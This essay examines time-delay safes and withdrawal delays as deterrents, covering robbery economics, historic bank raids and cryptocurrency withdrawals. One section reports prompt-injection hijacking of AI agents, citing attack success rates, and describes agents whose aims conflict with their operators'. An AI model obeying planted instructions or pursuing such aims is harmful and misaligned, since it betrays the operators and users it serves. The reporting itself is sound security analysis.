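# Time-delay safes and withdrawal delays as deterrence against attackers

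## What a delay meant to deter attackers is

A deterrent delay is a waiting period set longer than an attacker is willing to remain exposed to being detected, stopped or caught. For example, a shop safe might open ten minutes after someone enters the right code. A robber can force the clerk to enter the code, but neither of them can shorten the wait. The robber must either stay in the shop until the safe opens or leave with only what is in the till.

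Two masked people, one with a knife, went behind the counter of a pharmacy in Richmond Hill, Ontario, and demanded cash. According to the police account in Global News' *Attempted Richmond Hill pharmacy robbery foiled by safe-timer delay*, the pharmacist told them the safe was on a timer and would not open until the time ran out, and the robbery failed.

Banks, shops, pharmacies and some holders of cryptocurrency use such delays. The same reasoning might apply to autonomous software agents, though an agent is not physically at the scene as a robber is.

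### Correction, response and deterrence

A delay can do three jobs, and they call for different lengths.

One purpose of a delay, unrelated to attackers, is to let people correct mistakes. A clerk who types one zero too many can cancel the payment if it has not yet gone out. This requires a cancellation path, a way for the owner to stop a pending action before the delay ends. The right length for the delay depends on how long people need to notice an error.

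Another job of a delay is to give defenders time to arrive. *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010), a set of training slides from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, lays this out as a timeline. An intruder sets off a first alarm, somebody assesses it, and guards travel to the spot and interrupt the intruder. The system works if the guards interrupt the intruder before the task is finished. If guards need eight minutes from the first alarm, the barriers still in the intruder's way when it goes off must hold for more than eight minutes. Delay therefore counts only after detection, so a door that takes an hour to cut through gives guards no extra time if the cutting sets off no alarm.

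The remaining purpose of a delay is to make the attacker unwilling to wait. This can work even when nobody would have come in time. Suppose the police need twenty minutes to reach a shop whose safe opens in ten. The safe fails on Sandia's timeline because the robber finishes before the police arrive. But the robber doesn't know how long the police will take. A robber who thinks a patrol car might turn up in the sixth minute, or that a customer might walk in and telephone, may well leave in the second minute. This deterrence depends on the robber believing that somebody might come, so a ten-minute wait only inconveniences a robber in a place where everyone knows that nobody will.

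Security engineers are wary of relying on deterrence. Sandia National Laboratories lists it as one way of preventing theft and sabotage, but calls it "impossible to measure" and bases the rest of its method on detection, delay and response. That caution suits nuclear sites, where attacks are so rare that nobody can tell whether their absence is due to deterrence or to a lack of would-be attackers. Robberies of banks and shops are common enough to count before and after a change, so researchers can at least gather evidence about deterrence there.

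### How the locks work

Two devices have similar names. A time lock cannot be opened before a preset hour, even with the right combination. When they close, staff set a timer on the inside of the vault door, say for fourteen hours, and the bolts stay locked until it runs down. Makers developed time locks because criminals were kidnapping bankers at night and forcing them to reveal the combination, which cannot open a time-locked vault until morning.

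A time-delay lock can be opened at any hour, but only after a fixed wait that starts when the right code is entered. In the mechanical version described in Dunckel's *Holdup Delay Locks* (1988), the user dials the combination, waits between 4 and 30 minutes (usually 15), and then has a grace period of 2 to 3 minutes to make the last turn of the dial. A user who misses the grace period has to dial and wait again. Electronic locks follow the same sequence. For one current series, dormakaba's *How to Enable/Disable Time Delay* gives a delay range of up to 99 minutes, followed by a confirmation window in which users must identify themselves again.

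That second entry makes robbery harder because a frightened clerk must still be there, and still cooperating, when the window opens. But Dunckel warned that if employees are inattentive during this window, anyone can get at the contents.

Many of these locks also accept a duress code, a second code that staff enter when someone is threatening them. To the robber, entering it looks like ordinary compliance, but the lock sends a silent alarm to a monitoring centre as it starts its usual timer. The alarm provides the detection that Sandia's timeline requires, and the wait meant to deter the robber also gives the police time to travel. Some locks can make the wait longer under duress than in normal use. On one dormakaba system, the owner can set a separate duress delay of between one second and just under 100 minutes, and can vary it by time of day. The company ships the lock with this function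 switched off.

### Effort, risk and reward

The theory behind these devices comes from situational crime prevention, a branch of criminology that studies the settings of crimes more than the character of criminals. Felson and Clarke (1998), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, argued that a predatory crime needs a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian at the same place and time. The guardian is seldom a police officer and can be anyone whose presence discourages the crime, such as a neighbour, a doorman or a co-worker. Prevention means making the crime look harder, riskier or less rewarding to a potential offender, and removing excuses for it.

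*Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* (Cornish and Clarke, 2003) extended the scheme to 25 techniques in response to the critic Richard Wortley, who argued that settings can also provoke people into crimes they had not been considering. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* groups the techniques under effort, risk, reward, provocation and excuses.

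A time-delay safe fits this scheme a little awkwardly. Waiting takes hardly any effort and doesn't change the amount of money in the safe, but it raises the robber's risk because a capable guardian may appear at any minute. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of Bank Robbery*, a guide for police, lists such safes both as a way to limit the cash that staff can hand over and as a way to slow the robbery. According to the guide, a slow robbery may raise the robber's perception of risk and will sometimes lead him to give up. Hoogland, a security specialist, similarly told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that robbers know a longer stay means more witnesses and a better chance that the police arrive.

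According to the guide, 98 percent of the banks robbed in 2001 had alarm systems. This doesn't prove that alarms are useless, since the figure leaves out banks that weren't robbed. But research from the 1980s found that robbers weren't concerned about alarms because they expected to be gone before anyone raised the alarm or the police arrived. A delay takes away that expectation, so an alarm matters more to a robber who has to stay fifteen minutes than to one who plans to stay two.

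There are fewer hard numbers on slowing robberies. The guide cites a Canadian bank that cut robberies by 65 percent in two years with cash dispensers that make tellers leave the window to fetch money. The dispensers also limit how much a teller can withdraw, so the drop cannot be attributed to the slower pace alone.

Deterrence depends on what offenders believe. According to *Anticipatory Benefits in Crime Prevention*, opportunity is a perception, "more or less realistic", and tactics that reduce crime do so by changing it. Clarke and Eck observe that offenders often think a measure is in force before it is, which can deter them early. Other mistaken beliefs can weaken deterrence. According to the police guide, bank robbers tend to overestimate the takings and underestimate the chance of arrest.

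Wortley's objection also applies to delays. In Cornish and Clarke's summary, he warned that the harder forms of prevention are easy to notice and may provoke offenders. An armed robber who learns that the safe will stay shut for fifteen minutes is frustrated and close to staff he could hurt. Cornish and Clarke accepted that some measures can backfire in some circumstances, but held that Wortley's account does not fit most crimes.

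### Cryptocurrency transfers

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin is a ledger, kept jointly by many computers, that records which keys control which coins. To pay someone, the owner uses software that signs a message with a private key, a secret number that authorises the transfer. The computers that keep the ledger check the signature against the matching public key and add the transfer. They do not check who is using the private key or why. Once they have confirmed the transfer, no bank or card company can reverse it, and the owner gets the coins back only if the recipient returns them.

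Anyone who has the private key can take the coins, whether they copied it from a computer or used violence to get it from the owner. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin from staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, says that a private key cannot be changed or replaced once it exists. An owner who suspects that a thief has a copy can therefore only try to move the coins to a new key before the thief takes them.

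The bulletin distinguishes between hot and cold cryptocurrency wallets. A hot wallet keeps its keys online and can pay out at once, which is convenient but leaves it open to attack over the internet. A cold wallet keeps its keys offline, for example on a USB drive or a sheet of paper. Owners can keep their own keys or leave them with a custodian, often an exchange, which will usually run both kinds of wallet.

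A plain transfer takes only as long as the network needs to confirm it, so someone has to add any longer delay. An exchange can hold each withdrawal for a day before signing it, or the owner can put the coins in a Bitcoin vault, which forces them through a public waiting period before they can be spent freely. Against a wrench attack, the use of violence or threats to make a person hand over cryptocurrency, the delay resembles the shop safe because the attacker has to stay near the victim or come back. A thief in another country who has copied the key is unlikely to be interrupted in person, but the owner may notice the pending withdrawal and cancel it.

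### AI agents, compromised and hostile

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out actions in the outside world. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an agent as at least one generative model plus software that equips the model with tools. The tools let an agent send email, run programs, edit files or make payments, sometimes with little or no human oversight.

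A compromised agent is one steered by an outsider, usually through hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces hijacking to an old weakness in computer security, the lack of a clear line between trusted instructions and untrusted data. An agent receives its operator's orders and the material it is working on as a single stream of text, so if an attacker plants instructions in an email, a file or a web page, the agent may carry them out when it reads them. CAISI's staff and British colleagues wrote new attacks against a model released in October 2024 and raised the success rate from 11 percent to 81 percent. In a separate test of five malicious tasks, their attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time with one try at each task and 80 percent with 25 tries.

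Newer models resist prompt injection better, but they are not immune. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models from nine developers. Of their 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. A low success rate gives little protection if an attacker can keep trying without penalty. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers were still running such contests in August 2026, with scenarios built around irreversible harm such as destroyed data and unintended payments.

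A hostile agent is one that itself pursues an aim its operator would reject, even if no outsider is involved. The more common word is "misaligned", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as ASIS International quotes it, applies to systems whose goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. CAISI likewise separates attacks on models from the risk that an uncompromised model behaves harmfully. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes another case, in which criminals use their own agents as tools for a cyberattack.

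Whether an agent is compromised or hostile determines who would have to lose patience for a delay to deter the attack. A compromised agent has a person behind it who may be weighing risk against reward, though that person is far away and may have hundreds of other attempts running. If the agent itself is hostile, no such person is involved, and it isn't clear that the agent has anything to lose by waiting.

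### Four points of comparison

Bank safes, pharmacy safes, cryptocurrency withdrawals and AI agents differ on four points that bear on whether a wait deters.

One factor in how well a delay deters robbers is how fast their risk of capture grows during the wait. The hazard rate is the chance that a robber who has not yet been caught will be caught in the next unit of time. At a steady 5 percent a minute, a robber who stays three minutes has about a 14 percent chance of capture, and one who stays ten minutes has about a 40 percent chance. After a silent alarm, however, the rate may stay near zero until a police car could arrive, and then jump. If the jump comes between eight and twelve minutes, a twelve-minute delay is much riskier for the robber than an eight-minute one.

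The cost of capture is what the attacker loses if caught, measured in the same units as the prize. It is large for a bank robber in the United States. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, about 80 percent of those convicted go to prison, and the average sentence is 137 months. In the same guide, the Center cautions that many robbers do not know this, and that offenders give more weight to the reward than to a heavier penalty. The prize, hazard rate and cost of capture together determine the break-even delay, the wait at which the expected gain from an attack falls to zero.

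An override is any code, key or person that can shorten or skip the delay, and overrides are common. Some safes accept a code that opens them instantly. Others have a code for the armoured-car courier, who can skip the wait if a member of staff also enters a valid code. The most common override is probably an open door. A detective quoted by the Alberta College of Pharmacy had visited several pharmacies where staff left the time-delayed safe open for convenience. A robber who knows of an override, or suspects there is one, has a reason to threaten the person who holds it instead of leaving. A cancellation path doesn't create this reason, since it can only stop the payout, but an attacker who is holding the owner captive can keep the owner from using it.

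Finally, deterrence depends on whether the attacker knows about the delay beforehand. An attacker who knows may never start. If he finds out only at the counter, the staff are in danger while he decides what to do. Businesses therefore advertise their delay locks, though Dunckel advised them not to hint at how long the wait was and to keep the safe out of public view, so that nobody could study the routine and plan around it.

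Advertising a delay reaches only some of the attackers it is meant to deter. The police guide estimates that fewer than 20 percent of bank robbers look over the target in advance, and those who do are more often armed groups, which are best able to plan for a wait. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Summary of Responses to Robbery of Convenience Stores* says that some robbers do not believe signs announcing that little cash is on hand, and others do not care.

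## How long bank robbers stay: evidence from Italy

In the mid-2000s Italy had about 3,000 bank robberies a year, more than the rest of Europe combined. After each one, the branch manager filled in a form recording the number of robbers, their weapons, the amount taken and how many minutes the robbery lasted, which surveillance cameras helped to reconstruct. *Optimizing Criminal Behaviour and the Disutility of Prison* (Mastrobuoni and Rivers, 2019) uses these forms to estimate how much each robber would have paid to avoid prison. The same method helps to work out how long a delay must be before it is no longer worthwhile for robbers to wait for the money.

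The two economists studied 4,969 robberies from 2005 to 2007. The average robbery lasted 4.27 minutes and brought in about €16,000, or roughly €8,700 for each robber, since two-thirds of the robberies involved more than one person. Only 15 percent involved firearms, and most of the other robbers carried knives or makeshift weapons. Police made arrests in 6.6 percent of cases.

Mastrobuoni had earlier studied the same robberies on his own in *Optimizing Behavior During Bank Robberies* (2009). The paper's subtitle refers to the "two minute rule", which comes from a Robert Crais thriller in which professionals leave a bank after two minutes with or without the money. Most of the Italian robbers stayed longer, with 72 percent of the robberies still going on after two minutes. The share fell to 38 percent after three minutes, 12 percent after five and about 5 percent after ten.

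A ten-minute delay would therefore have outlasted nearly all of these robberies. But the robbers were mostly emptying tills, so they could start taking money at once and leave with it at any moment. The length of their stays does not directly show how long they would have waited for a safe holding far more. Estimating that requires knowing how fast the risk built up and how much the robbers had to lose.

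### The risk of arrest, minute by minute

The hazard rate for each minute is the number of arrests in that minute divided by the number of robberies still under way. The counts below come from Mastrobuoni and Rivers.

| Minute | Robberies under way at its start | Robberies of that length ending in arrest | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,969 | 20 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 4,677 | 71 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 3,565 | 101 | 2.8% |
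| 4 | 1,867 | 31 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 1,351 | 51 | 3.8% |
| 6 | 602 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 7 | 527 | 5 | 0.9% |
| 8 | 473 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 9 | 421 | 0 | 0.0% |
| 10 | 409 | 20 | 4.9% |

The peaks at five and ten minutes are probably due in part to rounding. Managers recorded 12 robberies as ending in the ninth minute, 185 in the tenth and 4 in the eleventh. When the minutes are pooled to smooth this out, the hazard rate is 1.7 percent a minute over the first five minutes, 1.2 percent over the next five and 1.1 percent from then until the thirtieth minute. It averaged 1.5 percent over all the minutes that robbers spent in these banks.

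The robbers still inside after ten minutes are not a fair sample, since they may have picked a quiet branch or posted a lookout. The tenth minute may therefore be more dangerous than the third, even though these figures seem to suggest otherwise. In an early draft, *Everybody Stay Cool, This Is a Robbery* (2009), Mastrobuoni fitted several curves to robberies of up to nine minutes, and every curve that could rise or fall showed the risk rising with time. He and Rivers later settled on a constant risk because it was simpler and gave very similar results over the range of times when most robberies ended.

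About 41 percent of the arrests came after the robbers had left the bank. Mastrobuoni and Rivers found that a longer stay had almost no effect on the chance of a later arrest, so these arrests count toward the total risk of robbing a bank but not toward the risk of staying another minute. Excluding them cuts the average hazard rate from 1.5 to about 0.9 percent a minute.

The hazard rate also varied between robberies. It was roughly 40 percent lower for robbers who wore masks or worked in pairs than for others, and a security guard raised it by about 50 percent. Between three and four in the afternoon, when most branches were closing, it was around 80 percent lower than in the morning. Some of these differences reflect who chose to rob in that way or at that hour, but they suggest that the same lock can be a strong deterrent in one branch and a weak one in another.

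### How a robber's stay reveals the cost of capture

Suppose a robber collects *y* euros a minute. Let *F(t)* be the chance that police catch him within *t* minutes, and let *D* be the cost of capture. The expected value of staying *t* minutes is then:

**V(t) = [1 − F(t)] × yt − F(t) × D**

The first part is the haul multiplied by the chance of escaping, and the second is what the robber loses if caught multiplied by the chance of being caught.

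Now consider a robber deciding whether to stay one more minute. The minute would bring him another *y* euros. It also carries a chance *h*, the hazard rate, of losing both *D* and the money already in the bag, which is *yt*. Staying pays as long as *y* is greater than *h* × (*yt* + *D*), and the best moment to leave is when the two are equal. Rearranging that equality gives the cost of capture:

**D = y/h − yt**

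An observer who knows how fast the money comes in, the hazard of capture and when the robber chose to leave can calculate what capture would have cost him. The Italian averages give a rough example. A haul of €16,000 in 4.27 minutes is about €3,750 a minute. Dividing by a hazard of 1.5 percent a minute gives €250,000, and subtracting the €16,000 already taken leaves about €234,000.

Mastrobuoni and Rivers made a more careful estimate, using the robbers' methods and the features of the branch to estimate the haul per minute and the hazard of arrest separately for each robbery. They also did the calculation per robber and counted only arrests inside the bank in the hazard. Their median cost of capture was about €285,000, assuming robbers had only a general idea of what they would collect. If robbers knew the exact amount, the median falls to €208,000.

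These are large sums for people sharing €16,000, but they cover a whole prison term. In a sample of 96 robbers convicted in Piedmont, the average sentence was 3.5 years. Spread over the expected sentence, the median cost is between €67,000 and €130,000 a year, depending on the model and on how heavily robbers discount the future. A typical serial robber could expect to steal about €75,000 a year, so lost income from robbery would account for much of the cost.

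In an earlier paper, Mastrobuoni used largely the same records and got much lower estimates, with a median of about €44,500 and a mean of €71,000. He calculated that an extra minute brought each robber only about €1,000, roughly half what it would be if the haul grew in proportion to time. The estimates were also sensitive to small errors in the recorded durations. Correcting for a 10 percent understatement of the gain from an extra minute nearly doubled both the median and the mean.

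British data also point to a lower cost of capture. According to Scientific American's *The Return on the Average Bank Robbery Is “Rubbish”*, the economists Barry Reilly, Neil Rickman and Robert Witt obtained confidential records of 364 bank raids, which involved an average of 1.6 robbers and brought in an average of $31,900. Their figures implied a cost of capture of about £33,500. Mastrobuoni and Rivers object that the British team divided the average haul by the average odds of arrest, which can mislead badly when robbers differ in both. The same objection applies to the €234,000 above, so that figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

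Another reason for caution is that the model's predicted stay is a small difference between two large numbers. The best time to leave is 1/*h* minus *D*/*y*, which with the Italian averages is 66.7 minutes minus 62.4 minutes, or about four minutes. A 7 percent rise in *D*, the cost of capture, would reduce the stay to zero. Mastrobuoni and Rivers calculate that, at one plausible discount rate, sentences only 3 percent longer would reduce half of the robberies to zero minutes. It is hard to believe that robbers are so sensitive, so the model is better for roughly estimating *D* than for predicting how robbers would respond to a small change in it.

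Once Mastrobuoni and Rivers counted later arrests, the average robbery had a negative expected value, a loss of €12,782 per robber. To explain why people robbed banks anyway, they infer that robbery has some fixed return besides the money, and suggest the rush of committing a violent act. Robbers who gave little thought to being arrested afterwards would behave the same way. On either explanation, some people will rob a bank even when the cash alone does not justify the risk.

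### Abler robbers have more to lose

Some robbers consistently did better than their methods and choice of bank would predict. Mastrobuoni and Rivers call this difference ability, and infer it from how hauls, arrests and lengths of stay vary together. Robbers with enough extra ability to double their haul per minute had a 14 percent lower hazard of arrest inside the bank and were about a quarter less likely to be arrested later. Their cost of capture was also 115 percent higher, possibly because they give up more income in prison.

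The earlier paper had a similar result. Mastrobuoni split the robbers by the model's estimate of how strongly they would react to longer sentences. The more responsive half had an average cost of capture of €133,000, against €31,000 for the rest. That half included nearly all the robbers with firearms, and 64 percent of the robbers in it wore masks, compared with 27 percent in the other half.

The Italian evidence is encouraging for anyone installing a delay, because the robbers who steal the most also have the most to lose by waiting. The robbers whom a delay influences least have little to lose and may be less predictable.

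### The break-even delay

With a delay lock, the robber gets nothing from the safe until *d* minutes have passed and then gets the whole prize *Y* at once, instead of collecting a little each minute. Mastrobuoni and Rivers do not analyse this case, but their model extends to it in a few steps.

With a constant hazard, the chance of lasting *d* minutes without capture is e^(−hd). The expected value of waiting is therefore:

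**e^(−hd) × Y − [1 − e^(−hd)] × D**

Setting this to zero and collecting the terms gives e^(−hd) × (Y + D) = D, and taking logarithms gives the break-even delay:

**d = ln(1 + Y/D) / h**

With a hazard of 1.5 percent a minute, a prize of €16,000 and a cost of capture of €234,000, the break-even delay is about 4.4 minutes. It rises to about 20 minutes if the safe holds €80,000, and to about 35 minutes if the prize stays at €16,000 but the robber has only a tenth as much to lose.

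The first result is very close to the average stay of 4.27 minutes, but it does not confirm the model. The €234,000 was itself calculated from the length of stay, so the formula roughly reproduces that length. The formula is still useful for scaling the delay to the amount in the safe. As a rule of thumb, a safe holding five times the usual haul needs a delay a little under five times the usual stay. Scaling matters because losses are usually much higher when robbers get into the vault than when they rob the teller windows, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing.

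The economists' own estimates of *D* show how much robbers differ. The next table uses the average haul per robber, about €8,700, and the hazard of 0.9 percent a minute, which counts only arrests inside the bank.

| Robber's place in the range of costs of capture | Cost of capture | Break-even delay, usual haul | Break-even delay, five times the haul |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | €40,000 | 22 minutes | 82 minutes |
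| 25th percentile | €146,000 | 6 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Median | €285,000 | 3 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 75th percentile | €584,000 | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 95th percentile | €1,971,000 | under 1 minute | 2 minutes |

With the lower median of €208,000, the two delays for the median robber become about 5 and 21 minutes. On either estimate, a five-minute wait would be too short to deter the median robber if the safe held five times the usual haul. Five minutes is the minimum for the Canadian pharmacy safes discussed later.

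The table uses the same hazard for every robber. Abler robbers actually face a lower hazard, which lets them wait longer, but they also lose more if caught, and this second effect is larger. For the larger prize, the break-even delay is 16 minutes for the median robber and would be about 9 minutes for one who takes twice as much per minute.

No single delay deters everyone. The formula gives ever longer waits as the hazard or the cost of capture approaches zero. In a place so isolated that the hazard was 0.1 percent a minute, a robber who stood to lose €234,000 would find it worthwhile to wait more than an hour for €16,000 and nearly five hours for €80,000. A robber who did not care about prison would find any wait worthwhile, and a longer timer would only prolong the danger to staff.

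### When the police are on their way

A constant hazard is unrealistic when there is a silent alarm, because the risk of capture jumps once the police can arrive. Suppose they take eight minutes to get there, and the hazard is zero until then and 0.3 a minute afterwards, or roughly a one-in-four chance of capture in each minute. For the €80,000 safe and a cost of capture of €234,000, the break-even delay is about 9 minutes. A seven-minute delay would achieve almost nothing, because the robber could leave before the police arrived.

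When the risk of capture jumps, the break-even delay also depends much less on how the robber feels about prison. If his cost of capture is cut to a tenth, the break-even delay rises only to 13 minutes, compared with 99 minutes at a constant risk of 1.5 percent a minute. For a bank with a reliable alarm, the useful delay is therefore one that ends a little after the police normally arrive. Finding out the local response time is probably easier than estimating a robber's cost of capture.

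The Italian records show no clear jump of this kind. This may be because too few robbers stayed long enough for one to appear, or because the forms do not record when the alarm went off.

### Why the warning has to come first

The longer a robber has waited, the less risk remains before the safe opens, so the value of continuing to wait rises. Suppose again that the safe holds €80,000, with a 20-minute delay, a constant hazard of 1.5 percent and a cost of capture of €234,000. At the start, waiting has an expected value of about −€1,400, so the robber should leave. If he is still there ten minutes later, waiting out the rest is worth about +€36,000. A robber who stayed because he was confused, or because he thought the clerk was lying about the timer, now has good reason to wait until the safe opens.

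The robber also finds it harder to leave once he has emptied the tills, because waiting for the safe only extends a robbery that has already paid something. If he spends about the first four minutes taking the usual €16,000 while the timer runs, the break-even delay for the safe rises from about 20 minutes to 23.

A robber who leaves at once still risks arrest, since police later caught about 2.8 percent of those who got out of the bank. At the median cost of capture, that is an expected loss of about €8,000, nearly as much as the average robber's share of the haul. A sign on the door can use this risk to deter robbers, but a timer they discover at the counter cannot, because they have already taken on the risk by entering.

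Robbers had no warning of many Italian delay locks. Mastrobuoni and Rivers class time-delayers among the security devices that a robber may not be able to see, along with alarms and banknote tracing. Branches where a larger share of the devices were hidden lost less money per minute. They conclude that security devices mainly reduced the haul and did little to raise the chance of arrest. The records do not separate delay locks from the other devices, but a hidden lock can limit what a robber takes even if it cannot keep him from coming in.

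### Risk, other targets and missing robberies

The calculations above treat a robber as risk-neutral, so a one-in-ten chance of €100,000 is worth €10,000 to him. Mastrobuoni assumed this because he had no information about the robbers' wealth. He and Rivers later showed that, if wealth is proportional to the usual haul, risk aversion leaves the form of the equation unchanged and appears as a higher *D*. This works fairly well for familiar hauls, but less well for an unusually full safe. A cautious robber would value five hauls at less than five times one haul, so he would probably give up earlier than the table suggests.

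The formula also treats leaving as gaining nothing. A robber with another target will leave sooner. If he could expect to gain €10,000 elsewhere, after allowing for the risk, the 20-minute break-even delay for the €80,000 safe would fall to about 17 minutes. The bank with the lock benefits, though partly, perhaps, at the expense of whoever he robs next.

Bank robbery in Italy has become much rarer since the robberies described here. The Italian Banking Association (ABI, 2025) counted 51 robberies in 2024. In Giornale di Brescia's *Attacchi multivettoriali cyber e fisici*, Marco Iaconis, the association's head of crime research, put the current figure at about 60. Branch closures cannot explain most of the fall, because the number of robberies per 100 branches also fell, from 8.7 a year between 2000 and 2006 to 0.3 in 2024.

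Some of the remaining criminals prefer cash machines. The association's director general, Marco Elio Rottigni, wrote in Il Sole 24 Ore (2026) that attacks on these machines rose from 341 in 2024 to a provisional 461 in 2025, most of them with explosives. Gioia (2024) reports in *Sicurezza fisica* that 78 percent of the attacks in 2023 happened between two and five in the morning, when there is no clerk to threaten and attackers don't have to wait for a timer.

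Gioia reports that between 2003 and 2023 the annual amount stolen in robberies fell from €55.1 million to €1.8 million, while the amount taken from cash machines fell from €9.5 million to €3.5 million. Since both fell, most of the robberies seem to have disappeared rather than simply moved to cash machines, at least until the recent rise in cash machine attacks. The association credits cooperation between banks and police, better technology and staff training. None of its figures isolates the effect of delay locks.

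Finally, Mastrobuoni and Rivers dropped the 4.3 percent of robberies that lasted more than half an hour, reasoning that those robbers were probably after the vault and worked differently. That makes sense in a study of how people empty tills, but it removes the cases that matter most for delay locks, since they are likely to include robbers who wait for a safe to open. Including them raises the share of robberies still going on after ten minutes from about 5 percent to nearly 9.

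## Time locks in banks and shops, and robbers who wait

Banks first bought timed locks to stop gangs who were after the vault, the kind of robber that the Italian study left out. Milford History describes one such gang in Milford, New Hampshire. On October 19, 1874, six masked men followed Frederick Sawyer, cashier of the Souhegan National Bank, to his house and waited several hours for him to go to bed. They threatened to kill his baby and shut his family and the maid in two closets. Then they gagged Sawyer, took him to where the bank hid its duplicate keys, and stole many thousands of dollars in cash and more than $100,000 in securities.

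The robbers had seized the cashier, who could open the door, so a thicker door or a better combination lock would not have stopped them. They also had plenty of time, because nobody would notice he was missing at two in the morning.

Time locks have existed since at least 1831. But bankers were reluctant to buy a lock that would keep them out as well as thieves, according to Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks*. They changed their minds after gangs kidnapped several bank managers in the late 1860s. James Sargent, a lockmaker in Rochester, New York, then produced the first time lock to sell well.

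Sargent's Model 2 blocked the bolts of the vault door and did not act on the combination lock. A bank in Morrison, Illinois, was the first to use one, in 1874, according to My Time Machines' *Sargent & Greenleaf, Rochester, New York*. John Burge had already patented a time lock in 1872, and My Time Machines' *A brief history of the time lock industry* describes features of Sargent's first models as suspiciously similar to Burge's.

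To get past a time lock, a gang would have had to hold the cashier until morning, when staff and customers would be arriving at the bank.

### Great Barrington, 1875

The National Mahaiwe Bank in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, began using a Sargent time lock on a Tuesday in May 1875. That Friday night, eight robbers who had been watching the town for weeks broke into the home of the cashier, Frederick Deland. He described the night in a letter to his uncle, which The Berkshire Edge's *Part II* quotes at length.

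Deland told the robbers about the new lock. Their leader took the bank key and went to look. He came back an hour later, very agitated, and marched Deland to the bank. Deland opened the combination lock, but the bolts would not move. The leader tried them himself, then gave up. On the walk back he asked when and why the bank had fitted the lock, and admitted that it was "a pretty good thing".

The lock saved the vault's contents but did not deter the attack, because the gang did not know about it. They tied up the whole family, including Deland's sick father, who died within a month, and took some bonds from a desk. Deland wrote that the bank "came out of it very nicely" and that the suffering and loss had fallen "on the wrong parties".

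### Northfield, 1876

The leader of the robbers at Great Barrington believed the explanation about the time lock after he tried the bolts. Fifteen months later, in Northfield, Minnesota, members of the James-Younger gang heard a similar explanation and did not believe it.

Three members of a gang of eight robbers entered the First National Bank at about two in the afternoon on September 7, 1876, and ordered the acting cashier, Joseph Heywood, to open the safe. Heywood replied that it had a time lock and he could not open it. According to Huntington's *Robber and Hero*, an 1895 history based largely on eyewitness accounts, the robbers called this a lie. They hit Heywood on the head with a revolver, cut his neck slightly and fired a shot close to his head. Meanwhile, townspeople had armed themselves and were shooting at the rest of the gang in the street. As the last robber left the bank, he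 shot Heywood dead.

Heywood's story was false. The safe door was shut and bolted, but nobody had turned the dial to lock it. The robbers left with $26.70 and never touched the $15,000 in the vault, according to OCC's *Attack on Northfield National Bank*, a short history from the US bank regulator. The regulator concludes that they believed Heywood because they did not try to open the safe. But they beat him, so more likely they believed that the safe was locked but not that he was unable to open it.

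The gang had read about the lock. Chip DeMann, a local historian, told True West that the town's newspaper had announced a month earlier that the bank was getting a safe nobody could open before a certain hour. One of the dead robbers was carrying an article about it. But a bank normally needs its safe during business hours, so at two in the afternoon the robbers had good reason to doubt Heywood.

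A robber who doesn't believe that a safe has a time delay will think the person he is threatening is refusing to open it. In an unsigned letter to a Kansas City newspaper in 1872, the writer said that a man who refuses to open a safe at gunpoint "ought to die". HistoryNet says many historians attribute the letter to Jesse James.

The robbers' disbelief explains why they beat Heywood better than why they killed him. He had also tried to shut the vault door on one of them and had shouted "Murder!" Huntington attributed his death to revenge by a drunken man whose raid had failed. The raid lasted only seven minutes, according to the Northfield Historical Society's *1876 Bank Raid*, and gunfire outside ended it.

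### The Southland experiment

A shop cannot lock its cash away until the next morning, as a bank can at night, but it can use a time-delay lock or a drop safe. Clerks push banknotes into a drop safe through a slot and cannot open it, however long a robber waits.

In *Robbery Deterrence*, Crow and Bull (1975) reported an experiment in 120 Southern California convenience stores belonging to the Southland Corporation, the company behind 7-Eleven. They hired former armed robbers to help design deterrent measures and to rate how attractive each store would be to a robber. They used these ratings and the stores' past robberies to divide the stores into two closely matched groups of 60. A Southland manager tossed a coin to decide which group would get the measures.

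In that group, the researchers put up four signs. Two asked customers for small notes and exact change, one said the register held less than $35 at night, and one on the drop safe read "Clerk cannot open this safe". They trained 79 percent of the staff to keep little cash in the register, greet everyone who came in and watch for people loitering outside. Most of the stores also cleared advertisements from their windows so that passers-by could see in. Stores made few of the more expensive changes. Of the 58 advised to install new outside lighting, two did.

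Over the first eight months of 1975, stores with the measures had 40 robberies and stores without them had 57, so the stores with the measures had 30 percent fewer. Crow and Bull put the probability of this happening by chance at 2 percent, but they had calculated the chance of exactly 57 of the 97 robberies falling in the stores without the measures. The chance of 57 or more is about 5 percent, and the chance of so large a gap in either direction is about 10 percent. Most of the difference came from stores that had a record of frequent robberies and looked attractive to robbers. Among these, the stores with the measures had 5 robberies and those without had 18.

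The experiment provides little evidence about delay, because none of the measures was a time-delay safe. It's also unclear whether the cash limits worked, since robbers took about as much per robbery in both groups. Better visibility, more alert staff or the signs could each have produced the result.

Crow and Bull's interviews with victims are more useful for judging a delay. The victims thought the robberies lasted two and a half minutes on average, and somebody walked in during 5 of the 51. At that rate, if a robber waited ten minutes for a safe, there would be about a one-in-three chance of somebody walking in. Most of these robberies happened late at night, so the chance would probably be higher during the day.

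### Time-locked cash in Australian betting shops

Off-track betting shops in the Australian state of Victoria used timed locks. In *Cash Reduction and Robbery Prevention in Australian Betting Shops*, Clarke and McGrath (1990) compared robberies of these shops with robberies of banks and of commercial premises in general. The state betting agency ran about 430 outlets throughout the period. It introduced three measures in all but very low-risk country areas and posted notices about them at the entrances.

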